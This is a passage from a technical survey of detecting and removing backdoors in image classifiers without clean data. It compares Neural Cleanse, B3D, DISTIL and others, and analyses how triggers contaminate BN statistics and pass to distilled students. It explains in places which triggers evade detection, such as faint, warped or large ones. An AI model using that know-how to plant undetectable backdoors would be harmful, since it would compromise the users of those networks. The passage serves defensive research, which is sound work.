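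They also ran Neural Cleanse on the same reconstructions. On traffic-sign networks with white squares of various sizes, it missed the backdoors with 2-by-2, 12-by-12 and 16-by-16 squares, while DeepInspect found every one. In the original Neural Cleanse experiments, which used real images, squares larger than 14 by 14 also escaped detection, so the 16-by-16 failure may not be due to the reconstructions, though the other two could be.

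The second comparison used MNIST networks in which one trigger sent images to a random member of a set of target classes. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor with three, five and seven targets, and DeepInspect missed it only with seven. The three-target calculation above suggests that DeepInspect's test would also miss equally small triggers, so the triggers it recovered presumably differed enough in size for at least one target to stand out.

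DeepInspect and Neural Cleanse performed about equally well when clean images were available, so DeepInspect's advantage may come from handling poor reconstructions better. DeepInspect also scaled better. It was slower than Neural Cleanse on the two smaller tasks, but 5.3 times as fast on the ResNet-18 and 9.7 times as fast on the face networks.

DeepInspect can repair a network by fine-tuning it on reconstructed images, some of which have generated triggers added but keep their original labels. This reduced attack success rates from 97.4–100% to 7.4–9.7% and changed accuracy on clean images by at most one percentage point. By contrast, when Chen, Zeng and colleagues tried to repair a PubFig classifier with plain reconstructions, the classifier lost most of its accuracy. The tasks and repair procedures differ, so DeepInspect's repairs may not work as well elsewhere.

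DeepInspect's experiments used only fixed-pattern triggers and did not include warped, input-specific or source-specific ones. Chen, Fu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the method could choose source and target classes so that the trigger is not noticeably smaller than an ordinary change between classes, though this might weaken the attack.

*Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (2022) also tried detection on images from plain inversion. It used 20 two-class tasks made from MNIST and replaced the outlier test with a statistic with a fixed threshold of one half, which avoids the need to compare many classes. Each image started nearly blank and was adjusted until the network's confidence in its class exceeded 0.9. The study used MNIST because it is simple, and proposed improving the inversion to handle more complicated images.

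### Searching with queries alone

B3D, the method of Dong and colleagues, keeps the Neural Cleanse objective but estimates its gradient from queries. Each pixel of the mask is either 0 or 1. The probability that it is 1 is $g(\theta)$, where $g$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. At each step, B3D draws $k=50$ random masks $m_j$, measures the loss $F(m_j)$ of each, and estimates the gradient as

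$$\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}F(m_j)\cdot 2\big(m_j-g(\theta)\big).$$

If masks that include a pixel tend to have a higher loss, the estimate for that pixel is positive and gradient descent makes the pixel less likely to appear. B3D handles the pattern similarly, using small Gaussian changes instead of zeros and ones.

Dong and colleagues found that masks made of whole pixels are also less prone to one type of false alarm. For one class of a clean CIFAR-10 network, Neural Cleanse produced a faint mask covering much of the image, with a size of 20.48. The sizes for the other nine classes were between 30.10 and 44.82. The standard formula gives the smallest mask an anomaly index of about 4.3, so the clean network looked poisoned. Dong and colleagues also found that the median-deviation test works poorly with few classes, so they added a rule that flags any mask smaller than a quarter of the median.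 In the ten-class example, the target's mask size of 12 would just meet this rule, because a quarter of the median of 50 is 12.5.

For CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, B3D optimises 100 synthetic images per class, starting from uniformly random pixels and again using estimated gradients. It uses neither image priors nor BN statistics. The table gives the results for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with trigger sizes averaged over the poisoned networks.

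| Method and base set | False alarms in 50 clean networks | Missed out of 150 poisoned networks | Recovered size of a one-pixel trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, clean images | 8 | 2 | 0.588 |
| B3D, clean images | 2 | 3 | 0.820 |
| B3D, synthetic images | 3 | 2 | 3.734 |

Using synthetic images instead of clean ones barely changed the verdicts, but it made the recovered one-pixel triggers more than four times as large. The real trigger may work less reliably on synthetic images, or the search may find a different pattern. For 3-by-3 triggers, the sizes were similar, at 3.856 with synthetic images and 3.521 with clean ones.

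The choice of base set had a larger effect on identifying the target class. On VGG-16 networks with one-pixel triggers, B3D flagged the true target alone in 32 of 50 cases with clean images and 25 of 50 with synthetic ones. In most of the remaining cases, it flagged the true target along with other classes. These cases count as successes in the overall detection accuracy of 97.5%, as do the few in which B3D flagged only wrong classes.

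On the traffic signs, B3D classified all 172 networks correctly using synthetic images, including the 43 with 2-by-2 triggers. Neural Cleanse also found all 43 when it had clean images, which supports the suspicion that DeepInspect missed a 2-by-2 square because of its reconstructed images. B3D's images were no more realistic than DeepInspect's, but B3D used 100 per class and a different search.

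The ImageNet figure of 95.5% is weaker evidence for data-free detection. Images made from random pixels did not help at 224 by 224 pixels, so Dong and colleagues used 1,000 pictures from BigGAN, which was trained on ImageNet itself. B3D's evidence for synthetic images without outside data is therefore limited to 32-by-32 pictures. The ImageNet classifiers distinguished only ten classes, and the triggers were again small fixed patterns, blended into the image in some experiments.

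Even a low false-alarm rate matters on a platform that screens many uploads. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with synthetic images, B3D detected 98.7% of poisoned networks and raised false alarms for 6% of clean ones. If one upload in 100 were poisoned, only about 14% of its alarms would be correct:

$$\frac{0.01\times0.987}{0.01\times0.987+0.99\times0.06}\approx0.14.$$

An alarm would then be a reason to inspect the network more closely, not to reject it outright.

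### Classifying networks by their optimised images

TRIGS, the method of Hussein and colleagues, replaces the trigger search and the outlier test with a classifier trained on optimised images. Each class has two images, one optimised to raise its score and one to lower it. A network with 1,000 classes therefore gives 2,000 colour images, too many for the classifier to process easily. To reduce this input, one version of TRIGS records only 11 statistics at each pixel position, such as the minimum, median and standard deviation. It computes them over the score-raising images, the score-lowering images and both together, so the classifier receives 33 channels however many classes the network has.

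The next table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the method scores a randomly chosen poisoned network higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Images used | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet, vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising class scores | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Lowering class scores | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
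| Both | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Pixel statistics of both | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

Images that lower a score were more informative in every case. This matters for applying the same idea to DeepInversion, which makes images that raise the probability of a class. On CIFAR-10, detection using only such images was only slightly better than guessing, although TRIGS made them without BN statistics.

The classifier learned from 1,000 to 2,000 networks known to be clean or poisoned. To test how much data a defender would need to train such networks, Hussein and colleagues gave the defender a small, separate share of the Tiny ImageNet training images. With 6% of the images, detection remained excellent if the defender's networks had the same architecture as the suspect one, but the AUC fell to between about 0.8 and 0.9 if the architecture differed. Using 250 networks instead of 1,000 made little difference,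 but 100 were too few for good results.

That much preparation could be worthwhile for a platform that receives many networks for one task, but it makes less sense for a single rare-disease classifier. The results may also depend on how similar the test networks are. All 1,200 vision transformers started from the same pretrained weights and were trained for one more pass, whereas independent uploads could differ in many ways unrelated to backdoors. The tests also used only patch triggers.

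*Hypnopaedia-Aware Machine Unlearning via Psychometrics of Artificial Mental Imagery* (2024) treats parts of inverted images as possible triggers, places them on ordinary images and measures how strongly they push the network towards the suspected class. This test requires ordinary images, so the complete method is not data-free unless those images come from elsewhere.

### Searching with a diffusion model

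Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025), in *DISTIL*, try to prevent the trigger search from finding meaningless pixel changes. Their method uses a pretrained diffusion model to generate the trigger itself. For each pair of a source class and a target class, it starts from random noise and takes 50 steps towards a picture. At step $t$, the inspected network shifts the diffusion model's proposed mean $\mu_t$ for the next picture:

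$$\tilde\mu_t=\mu_t+\Sigma_t\,\nabla_{x_t}\log\frac{f_{\mathrm{tar}}(x_t)}{f_{\mathrm{src}}(x_t)}+\eta_t.$$

The gradient changes the unfinished picture $x_t$ so that the network scores it higher for the target class and lower for the source class. The diffusion model's variance, $\Sigma_t$, scales this change. The small random noise $\eta_t$ disrupts patterns that work only with exact pixel values. DISTIL accepts the finished picture $\delta$ if the network assigns it to the target class with high confidence, and otherwise tries again, up to five times.

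To judge the network, DISTIL adds $\delta$ to other images $x'$ from the source class and calculates

$$\mathrm{Score}(\delta)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[f_{\mathrm{tar}}(x'+\delta)-f_{\mathrm{src}}(x'+\delta)\big].$$

The network's score is the highest value over all pairs of classes. A generated picture could score highly in a clean network by containing an object of the target class. The supplement to *DISTIL* reports that clean networks instead produced noisy patterns that had little effect on other images.

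The name stands for "data-free inversion", which describes the search accurately but not the verdict. The search uses no clean images, although its diffusion model was trained on about 64 million pictures. The verdict relies on a score that needs held-out images from the source classes. A defender could try replacing those with reconstructed images, but the published accuracies were not measured that way.

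DISTIL averaged 88.5% accuracy on BackdoorBench, a public collection of poisoned networks to which Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues added 100 clean ones. DISTIL covered a wider range of triggers than DeepInspect or B3D. On CIFAR-10 it reached 94.9% for BadNets, 93.2% for input-specific triggers and 84.4% for warped ones, compared with 76.4%, 58.1% and 63.7% for Neural Cleanse. BTI-DBF, which uses clean images, did slightly better on warped triggers, at 86.8%.

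The second test used TrojAI, a series of increasingly difficult benchmark collections. DISTIL averaged 81.4% over six rounds. K-Arm, an earlier trigger search, did better in three of them, including the first, where it scored 91.3% and DISTIL 83.1%. In the hardest round, whose networks had up to 130 classes, DISTIL scored 80.4% and K-Arm 61.7%. The main paper reports these results as accuracies, but the supplement labels the same DISTIL figures as areas under the ROC curve, so comparisons with other papers need some caution.

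The diffusion model accounted for much of the performance in that round. Optimising pixels directly, without the diffusion model, reduced the score to 57.4%, even with clean images available for the search. The score was 76.9% without the added noise and 73.3% with fixed settings rather than settings tuned on TrojAI's training networks. The 73.3% score is closer to what a defender without known examples could expect.

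Checking every pair of classes is slow. The traffic-sign network has $43\times42=1806$ pairs, and checking took an average of 14.4 hours per network in the hardest TrojAI round. A faster version checks only one source class per target, the one whose average hidden representation is least similar to the target's. It took 0.2 hours and scored 75.6%. Computing those averages requires images of each class, or substitutes for them.

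*Randomized Channel Shuffling* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses "without clean datasets" in yet another sense. Its defender has no trusted images but does have the possibly poisoned training set, so someone who has only downloaded the network could not run the method. The method measures how features change when it shuffles channels in the last layers, then applies a median-deviation test to the classes.

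### Joining BN-guided reconstruction to a trigger search

None of these detectors uses BN statistics to reconstruct its base set. For the traffic-sign classifier, a combined procedure could work as follows:

1. Check that the file still contains separate means and variances for its batch-normalisation layers.
2. Run DeepInversion on batches with equal numbers of images from all 43 classes. With six images per class, 17 batches would give 102 reconstructions of each sign, about as many as B3D used.
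3. Set some reconstructions aside, and check that the network classifies the rest as intended.
4. Search for a small mask and pattern for each class.
5. Test the recovered triggers on the reconstructions set aside in step 3. A trigger that fails on them probably exploits details of particular images.
6. Apply the outlier test, then repeat the procedure from new random images to see whether the same class stands out.

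Using separate images and repeated runs is a sensible precaution, though it isn't part of an established protocol. Both help detect unstable reconstructions, but neither can correct an error that all the reconstructions share.

No published study appears to report the detection accuracy of this combination. The closest experiments each test only some of its steps together.

| Experiment | Source of the base set | What it tested |
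|---|---|---|
| Chen, Fu and colleagues | Plain inversion | Trigger search and verdict, on clean and poisoned networks |
| Dong and colleagues | Optimised noise, or BigGAN for ImageNet | Trigger search and verdict, on 572 clean and poisoned networks in the main experiments |
| Yin and colleagues | BN-guided inversion | Training and repairing ordinary networks, without backdoors |
| Chen, Zeng and colleagues | Inversion with a pretrained generator | Backdoor removal, without a verdict on clean networks |

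The results of the separate steps can't be combined into an estimate for the whole procedure. Yin and colleagues did not test how the teacher responded to reconstructions stamped with triggers. In a poisoned network, the stored statistics also come partly from triggered training images, which was not the case in their experiments.

B3D's results suggest that BN statistics could be most useful on larger images. On 32-by-32 images, optimised noise already gave nearly perfect verdicts, so better reconstructions could improve the verdicts only slightly, although they might help to identify the right target class. At 224 by 224 pixels, noise failed and Dong and colleagues needed BigGAN. DeepInversion produces recognisable pictures at that size without an outside generator, so it could in principle replace BigGAN.

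A few good reconstructions might be enough. Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, recovered triggers from a single clean image by searching on a version of the network that averages its predictions over random noise. Their method works mainly for patches, and their image was real, so the result does not show that one reconstruction would be enough, but it suggests that making sure the trigger works on the reconstructed images is more important than making a thousand more of them.

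A direct test could repeat B3D's ImageNet experiment, with its 50 clean and 150 poisoned networks, and change only the base set. Running the same search on real photographs, BigGAN pictures, plain reconstructions and BN-guided reconstructions would separate the effect of the images from that of the detector.

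## Whether reconstructions from a poisoned network contain the trigger

Reconstructions from a poisoned network may contain the trigger, although a detector that uses them in place of clean images relies on their being free of it. In the traffic-sign example, one training image in ten had a white square in its corner, and the batch-normalisation layers averaged the activations of those images with all the others. The BN penalty makes reconstructions match these averages, so it may add the square to them, or another pattern with the same effect on the network. The concern extends beyond DeepInversion because newer data-free methods, such as the one in *Towards Effective Data-Free Knowledge Distillation via Diverse Diffusion Augmentation* (2024), still use BN matching as a basic component.

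### How triggered images shift a mean and a variance

Consider one channel. Clean images give it activations with mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$, and triggered images give it mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$. If the poison rate is $\rho$, the mean over the whole training set is

$$\bar\mu = (1-\rho)\,\mu_c + \rho\,\mu_t .$$

The variance is the average squared activation minus the square of this mean. The average squared activation is $\sigma_c^2+\mu_c^2$ for clean images and $\sigma_t^2+\mu_t^2$ for triggered ones, which gives

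$$\bar\sigma^2 = (1-\rho)(\sigma_c^2+\mu_c^2)+\rho(\sigma_t^2+\mu_t^2)-\bar\mu^2 = (1-\rho)\,\sigma_c^2+\rho\,\sigma_t^2+\rho(1-\rho)(\mu_t-\mu_c)^2 .$$

Suppose the mean is 0 for clean images and 5 for triggered ones, and the variance is 1 for both. With a poison rate of 10%, the stored mean is 0.5 and the stored variance is $1+0.09\times25=3.25$. With a poison rate of 1%, they are 0.05 and about 1.25. The variance changes more than the mean because it depends on the square of the distance between the two means.

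At the 10% poison rate, a batch of perfectly clean reconstructions would have a BN penalty of $0.5+2.25=2.75$ on this channel. At 1%, the penalty would be about 0.30. Including triggered images in the right proportion would reduce the penalty to zero, but so would other changes. For example, if ordinary features gave the activations a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.8, the batch would match the stored mean and variance for the 10% rate without any triggered images. The penalty pushes the optimiser to produce some large activations in this channel, but it may do so without reconstructing the trigger.

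The example also exaggerates the effect in early layers, where the averages cover every position in the image. The white square fills 16 of 1,024 pixels, so at a 10% poison rate only about 0.16% of the activations in a full-resolution layer would come from it, giving a mean of 0.008 and a variance of 1.04. The last layers of a ResNet-18 for images of this size have only 16 positions. A response at one of them would give a mean of 0.03 and a variance of 1.16, and responses at several would raise both. The trigger therefore probably has the most influence in the deepest layers, which also contribute most to BN-guided reconstruction.

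All of this applies to backdoors that come from training on triggered images. An attacker who edits the weights of a finished network leaves no such trace in the averages, because the network computed them from images without the trigger.

### What a contaminated base set would do

The trigger is most likely to appear in reconstructions of the target class, because the attacker gives every triggered image that label. If the clean images divide evenly among $K$ classes, the share of target-class training images that contain the trigger is

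$$\frac{\rho}{\rho+(1-\rho)/K}.$$

With 43 classes, the share of target-class training images that contain the trigger is 83% at a poison rate of 10% and 30% at a poison rate of 1%. With ten classes, it is 53% and 9%. If model inversion worked perfectly and returned typical training images, most of its pictures of the target traffic sign would have a white square in the corner at the 10% poison rate, so more faithful reconstruction would make this problem worse.

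Chen and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on triggered images labelled as the target class would strengthen the link between the trigger and that class, which the repair is supposed to break.

The effect on a trigger search is less clear. In a batch with equal numbers of all 43 signs, only 2.3% of the images belong to the target class, too few to account for the 10% of triggered images in the stored statistics. Traces of the trigger in other classes would therefore also lower the BN penalty, although they would raise the class loss. If a reconstructed stop sign already contains half the square, the search only has to add the other half, so it would find a mask that is too small. A repair based on that mask would train the network to ignore an incomplete trigger.

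The mask would still identify the target class. A search for any other class would need a larger mask, because it would have to move the triggered pictures out of the target class by covering the square or overpowering it. Both effects widen the gap between the target and the other classes, so an outlier test might still find the backdoor despite the contamination.

Reconstructions might provide evidence of a backdoor. Sun and Kolter view a backdoor attack as adding triggered images to the target class's data distribution, and they recover triggers by synthesising images of that class. A defender could look for a pattern that recurs in the reconstructions of only one class and paste it onto reconstructions of the others. If the network then assigned them all to the first class, that would be strong evidence of a backdoor. The recurring pattern alone would be weak evidence, since reconstructions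 from clean networks also repeat incidental features, such as arms in images of dumbbells.

### Comparing the stored statistics with clean images

The shift in the statistics can also be used without any reconstruction. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, use it to find the channels responsible for a backdoor. They assume that activations in a poisoned network follow a mixture of two Gaussian distributions, one for clean images and one for triggered images. The two distributions nearly coincide in most channels, but their means are far apart in the few that carry the backdoor, which the researchers call backdoor neurons.

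The method passes some clean images through the network and measures each channel's mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. It then computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a Gaussian with these values and one with the stored values $\bar\mu$ and $\bar\sigma^2$:

$$D = \log\frac{\bar\sigma}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\bar\mu)^2}{2\bar\sigma^2}-\frac12 .$$

For the channel in the example, the divergence is 0.28 at a poison rate of 10% and 0.012 at 1%, so a low poison rate makes the channel much harder to pick out. The method removes every channel whose divergence is more than a set number of standard deviations above its layer's average: three for CIFAR-10 and four for Tiny ImageNet.

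Zheng and colleagues used 500 clean images to test this on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a poison rate of 10%. Across seven attacks, including warped and input-specific triggers, removing the channels lowered attack success rates from 94–100% to 0.6–7.0%. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, and the procedure took 0.39 seconds. On Tiny ImageNet, the procedure removed six of seven backdoors almost completely, but an attack that uses reflections as triggers still succeeded 24% of the time.

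These results suggest that poisoning leaves a usable trace in BN statistics. They do not give a false-alarm rate, because the experiments repaired networks already known to be poisoned. The threshold is relative to each layer, so the method could also remove some channels from a clean network.

The method needs clean images, although ten were enough for three of the attacks. BN-guided reconstructions could not replace them, because the BN penalty reduces the difference that the method needs to measure, between the images' means and variances and the stored ones. If the match were perfect, the divergence would be zero in every channel, whether or not the network had a backdoor. Images from a pretrained generator would not have this problem, but they could differ from the training images in many ordinary channels, which might obscure the few that indicate a backdoor.

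A second method by Zheng and colleagues looks for channels whose activations do not follow a single Gaussian. It needs the poisoned training set, which someone who has only downloaded the network does not have.

The party under suspicion also supplies the BN statistics and could have falsified them. Replacing them with values measured on clean images would defeat the comparison, but it would also stop the BN penalty from steering reconstructions towards the trigger.

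### Students that inherit the backdoor

Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, tested whether a backdoor can pass from a teacher to a student without the original training data. They trained ten poisoned teachers on CIFAR-10, each with a different trigger and a poison rate of 10%, and distilled each into a smaller student. When the student learned from 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, the attack success rate was at most 17.8%, and usually below 10%. With each of three data-free methods, between three and eight of the ten triggers succeeded more than 90% of the time.

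The first method, ZSKT, trains a generator to find images on which teacher and student disagree. Of the ten triggers, three had success rates between 93.9% and 96.9% on the students, three had rates between 37.8% and 74.4%, and four had rates below 18%. Hong and colleagues note that the triggers that failed to transfer tended to be spread over the whole image.

There is a simple reason why a search for disagreement might find the trigger. At first the student does not react to the trigger, so adding the trigger to an image changes the teacher's answer but not the student's. Hong and colleagues express this as

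$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta)\,\|\,S(x+\delta)\big)=\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta)\,\|\,S(x)\big)\ \ge\ \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big),$$

where $\delta$ is the trigger, $T$ the teacher and $S$ the student. A generator that maximises the disagreement therefore has an incentive to draw the trigger. The inequality does not show that it will, since many other patterns also cause disagreement.

The second method, CMI, is more relevant to BN-guided reconstruction. Fang, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Model Inversion for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation*, train a new generator for each batch of images, with the loss

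$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{inv}}=\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{bn}}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{cls}}+\gamma\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{adv}} .$$

CMI's first term is a BN penalty, so the method matches BN statistics. The second term is the class loss, and the third rewards disagreement between teacher and student. Another term discourages near-copies by making each new image easy to tell apart from those in earlier batches. When Hong and colleagues ran CMI with the settings that Fang and colleagues had published, the student inherited a watermark trigger with a success rate of 99.0% and a square trigger with 95.9%.

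The square had reached only 37.8% with ZSKT, which does not use BN statistics. This would be expected if BN matching brought the trigger into the images. But CMI differs from ZSKT in several other ways. Its student was also more accurate on the ordinary task (88.3% compared with 80.8%), so it may simply have learned more of everything the teacher could do.

*DHBE* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence on DeepInversion. Yan and colleagues distilled poisoned networks using a generator that searches for disagreement between teacher and student and does not match BN statistics. The attack success rate in the students averaged 50% and reached 98%. Images from DeepInversion and a related method gave similar results, but they report this comparison only briefly and without separate figures. Backdoors can therefore pass through BN-guided reconstructions, although these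 results do not suggest that BN matching makes transfer much more likely.

The images probably do not need to contain the trigger for the student to inherit the backdoor. The third method that Hong and colleagues tested trains the student on 10,000 patches cut from one large photograph, which the attacker never touched, instead of on generated images. The student still inherited two triggers, with success rates of 100% and 99.6%. Since the patches contained no triggers, the backdoor must have come through the teacher's outputs. A patch may happen to activate some of the same channels as the trigger, so that the teacher gives the target class a higher probability than it otherwise would. The student learns to reproduce this response, and over many patches it may learn the backdoor.

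Contaminated images can also give a student a backdoor when the teacher has none. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma (2025) gave a student manipulated images with triggers that a clean teacher already assigned to the target class, and the student learned the backdoor.

### Do the synthetic images activate the backdoor?

The images made by ZSKT and CMI do not visibly contain the original triggers, so Hong and colleagues looked for less visible signs. They trained a simple classifier to detect whether an image carried the trigger from the teacher's output scores alone, then applied it to the images used for distillation. With photograph patches, the classifier flagged three to four times as many images for a trigger that always transferred as for one that did not. There was no such pattern with synthetic images, and Hong and colleagues left the explanation to later work.

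They had more success with the channel shuffling that Cai and colleagues had introduced for detection. A backdoor tends to rely on a few strongly active channels, while ordinary recognition combines many. Randomly reordering the channels in the last layers therefore ruins most predictions on clean images but may leave those on triggered images intact. If $\tilde T$ is the teacher after shuffling, the score

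$$\mathcal S(x)=\log \mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde T(x)\,\|\,T(x)\big)$$

is low for images whose prediction survives. It separated triggered from clean images with an AUC of 0.984. Some of the synthetic images had scores in the range typical of triggered ones.

This is some evidence that optimising images against a poisoned network can produce ones that activate the backdoor, even if a person would not see a trigger in them. It is not conclusive, because optimised images often have unusually strong features, and an image that excites a few ordinary channels very strongly might also survive shuffling.

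### Pictures from a clean generator

Chen and colleagues found the opposite with a pretrained generator. They poisoned traffic-sign networks with several kinds of trigger, including squares and warps, and reconstructed 100 images per class with FreD. They also trained a classifier to recognise the triggers. It was 100% accurate on a held-out test set but detected no triggers in the reconstructions.

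The search might have missed triggered images that the generator could produce. To check this, Chen and colleagues added the trigger to each finished reconstruction and continued the search, aiming to get as close as possible to the triggered version. The trigger classifier still detected no triggers. They then poisoned the generator's own training images. The detection rate remained at zero when 1% or 2% of these images contained triggers, and was only 0.02 when half did. This agrees with earlier findings that GANs often leave out complex or rare objects altogether.

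These tests used one dataset and a classifier that recognises the original triggers. The classifier might miss a distorted fragment of a trigger that still activates the backdoor. Measuring how strongly the reconstructions activate the backdoor channels, or scoring the reconstructions by channel shuffling, would have covered that case.

### The equilibrium argument

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that a GAN trained on clean images cannot draw triggered ones. They treat training as a game between the generator $G$ and the discriminator $D$, with the payoff

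$$F(D,G)=\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathrm{real}}[D(x)]-\mathbb E_{x\sim G}[D(x)].$$

The discriminator tries to raise $F$, and the generator tries to lower it. At an equilibrium, neither can improve its position by changing alone.

Suppose a fraction $q$ of the generator's images contain the trigger and the rest are distributed exactly like the real images. If the discriminator gives triggered images lower scores than clean ones, the generator can gain by no longer producing them. Otherwise, the discriminator can gain by lowering their scores. Chen and colleagues prove that at least one of the two networks can always gain $q/2$ or more, provided every triggered image is at least a distance of 1 from every clean one. Since neither network can gain at an exact equilibrium, $q$ must be zero there.

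The conclusion is much weaker for a real GAN, which only ever approaches an equilibrium. The proof then needs to show that $q$ cannot be tiny. It assumes that a change in the code can move the picture at most $L$ times as far, and that codes longer than some length $B$ produce only meaningless pictures. If one code gives a triggered picture, the codes near it must give similar pictures. Random codes fall in that neighbourhood with a probability of at least

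$$q\ \ge\ \Big(\frac{1}{L\sqrt2}\Big)^{p}\,\frac{e^{-B^2/2}}{\Gamma(p/2+1)},$$

where $p$ is the number of entries in the code and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

For a typical code with 100 entries, $\Gamma(51)$ is $50!$, or about $3\times10^{64}$. Even if $L=1$ and the factor with $B$ is left out, both of which favour the proof, the bound is only

$$q\ \ge\ \frac{2^{-50}}{50!}\approx 3\times10^{-80}.$$

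Training would have to come within about $1.5\times10^{-80}$ of an equilibrium to rule out triggered pictures, but networks usually train in single-precision arithmetic, which has only about seven significant digits. A GAN could therefore be as close to equilibrium as anyone could measure and still generate a triggered picture for some rare code. Rarity offers limited protection because model inversion searches for codes that score well on the inspected network, rather than just sampling them at random.

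The distance assumption also excludes some triggers. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a white 4-by-4 square on a mid-grey corner changes 48 values by 0.5 each, which is a distance of $\sqrt{12}\approx3.5$. That satisfies the assumption unless a clean photograph happens to have a white corner of its own. But one invisible attack listed by Yan and colleagues changes each value by at most 3/255. In a 32-by-32 colour image, the total distance is then at most

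$$\sqrt{3072}\times\tfrac{3}{255}\approx0.65,$$

so the theorem does not apply. A trigger this faint is also one that a generator might reproduce by accident while drawing ordinary texture.

The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof. The proof's argument is still a sensible reason to expect few triggers from a clean generator. Nothing in the generator's training rewards drawing a white square in the corner of a sign, and the discriminator penalises the square if it is easy to notice.

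### How both findings can hold

Chen and colleagues' generator learned from clean photographs, and the poisoned network only influenced which of its pictures the search selected. ZSKT and CMI train their generators from random weights against the poisoned network, without any clean photographs to constrain them. The equilibrium argument covers neither these generators nor DeepInversion, which can change every pixel freely.

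The experiments also measured different outcomes. Chen and colleagues looked for the trigger in the pictures, while Hong and colleagues looked for the backdoor in a student trained on the teacher's answers. The photograph patches show that a student can inherit a backdoor from images that contain no trigger. Clean reconstructions could therefore still poison a student, so a backdoor in the student does not prove that the reconstructions contained the trigger.

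This makes the results of Hong and colleagues less alarming for a trigger search than they first appear. A trigger search looks for the suspect network's reaction to the trigger, so it needs that reaction to occur, and it does not train a new network on the suspect network's outputs. A repair that uses the suspect network's own predictions as labels is closer to distillation, and could preserve part of the backdoor even with clean images.

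BN-guided reconstructions fall between the two cases. Like CMI's images, they come from an optimiser guided by the poisoned network, but plain DeepInversion has no term that rewards disagreement with a student. The adaptive variant does, and if the student has not yet learned the backdoor, that term would reward images that contain the trigger, as in ZSKT. Plain DeepInversion therefore seems safer for a base set, although the adaptive variant produces better students. No published experiment seems to have run a trigger classifier on either kind of image, so this preference is based only on the reasoning above.

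### Distilling without the backdoor

Hong and colleagues propose a defence called Anti-Backdoor Data-Free KD (ABD), which has two stages. The first, Shuffling Vaccine, uses the channel-shuffling score while the student is learning. If a method generates its own images, an extra term discourages it from producing images whose predictions persist after shuffling. If the images come from elsewhere, such as the photograph patches, suspicious ones get less weight in the student's loss.

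A random shuffle does not always expose the trigger. The defender has no triggered images to test the shuffle with, so ABD scores a sample of distillation images and checks whether an unusually large share have very low scores. If not, it tries another shuffle, up to eight times.

The second stage, Self-Retrospection, treats the student itself as a suspect near the end of training. It solves

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\delta}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{KL}\big(S_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,S_\theta(x_i+\delta)\big).$$

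This resembles the repair objective used by Chen and colleagues, except that the student's own answers replace the correct labels.

The table gives the student's accuracy on clean images, followed by the attack success rate.

| Distillation images | Trigger | Without ABD | With ABD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZSKT | Watermark | 82.7%, 93.9% | 78.2%, 22.5% |
| ZSKT | Grid | 71.9%, 96.9% | 68.3%, 0.7% |
| CMI | Watermark | 89.1%, 99.0% | 79.8%, 8.0% |
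| CMI | Square | 88.3%, 95.9% | 83.2%, 6.0% |
| Photograph patches | Watermark | 82.3%, 100% | 62.3%, 21.8% |
| Photograph patches | Grid | 79.8%, 99.6% | 78.2%, 14.5% |

ABD weakened every backdoor but left some of them usable, and it lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 20 points. Hong and colleagues attribute this loss to the lack of clean data, which makes it hard to distinguish the backdoor's features from those of the ordinary task. Both stages helped in tests with ZSKT and shuffles that had not passed the check. Shuffling alone reduced the grid trigger's success rate to 0.3% but left the watermark's at 57.0%, and adding the second stage reduced the watermark's to 22.5%.

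DHBE, the method of Yan and colleagues, starts with a copy of the poisoned network as the student and trains two generators against it. One draws images $x$ on which student and teacher disagree. The other draws small patches $p$ that change the student's answers as much as possible when pasted at random positions. The student minimises

$$\lVert T(x)-S(x)\rVert_1+\lambda\,\lVert S(x)-S(x+p)\rVert_1 ,$$

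with $\lambda=0.1$. The first term preserves what the teacher knows, including the backdoor, and the second makes the student insensitive to small patches.

The method depends on triggers being small compared with the differences between classes. Yan and colleagues estimate that turning the average CIFAR-10 cat into a dog, the closest pair of classes, requires a total pixel change of about 283. A 5-by-5 square trigger changes the image by at most 75. A square would have to be about 10 by 10 pixels to reach 283, which would make it easy to notice. The margin is smaller in tasks with very similar classes, such as face recognition, although DHBE also worked in a test with 100 faces.

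On nine poisoned CIFAR-10 networks, DHBE reduced the average attack success rate from 87.3% to 1.6%, while average accuracy fell from 94.95% to 94.27%. The repair from Neural Cleanse left an average success rate of 19.7%, although Yan and colleagues gave it 1,000 clean images and the target class. Another repair, which models a whole distribution of possible triggers, received the same information and reduced the rate to 0.3%.

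DHBE also withstood a stronger attack that pastes the trigger onto an image nine times. For BadNets triggers, the repetition raised the average success rate from 2.2% to 60.5% in networks repaired by ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 1.2% in those repaired by DHBE. A network can therefore still contain a weakened backdoor even if a single trigger rarely works.

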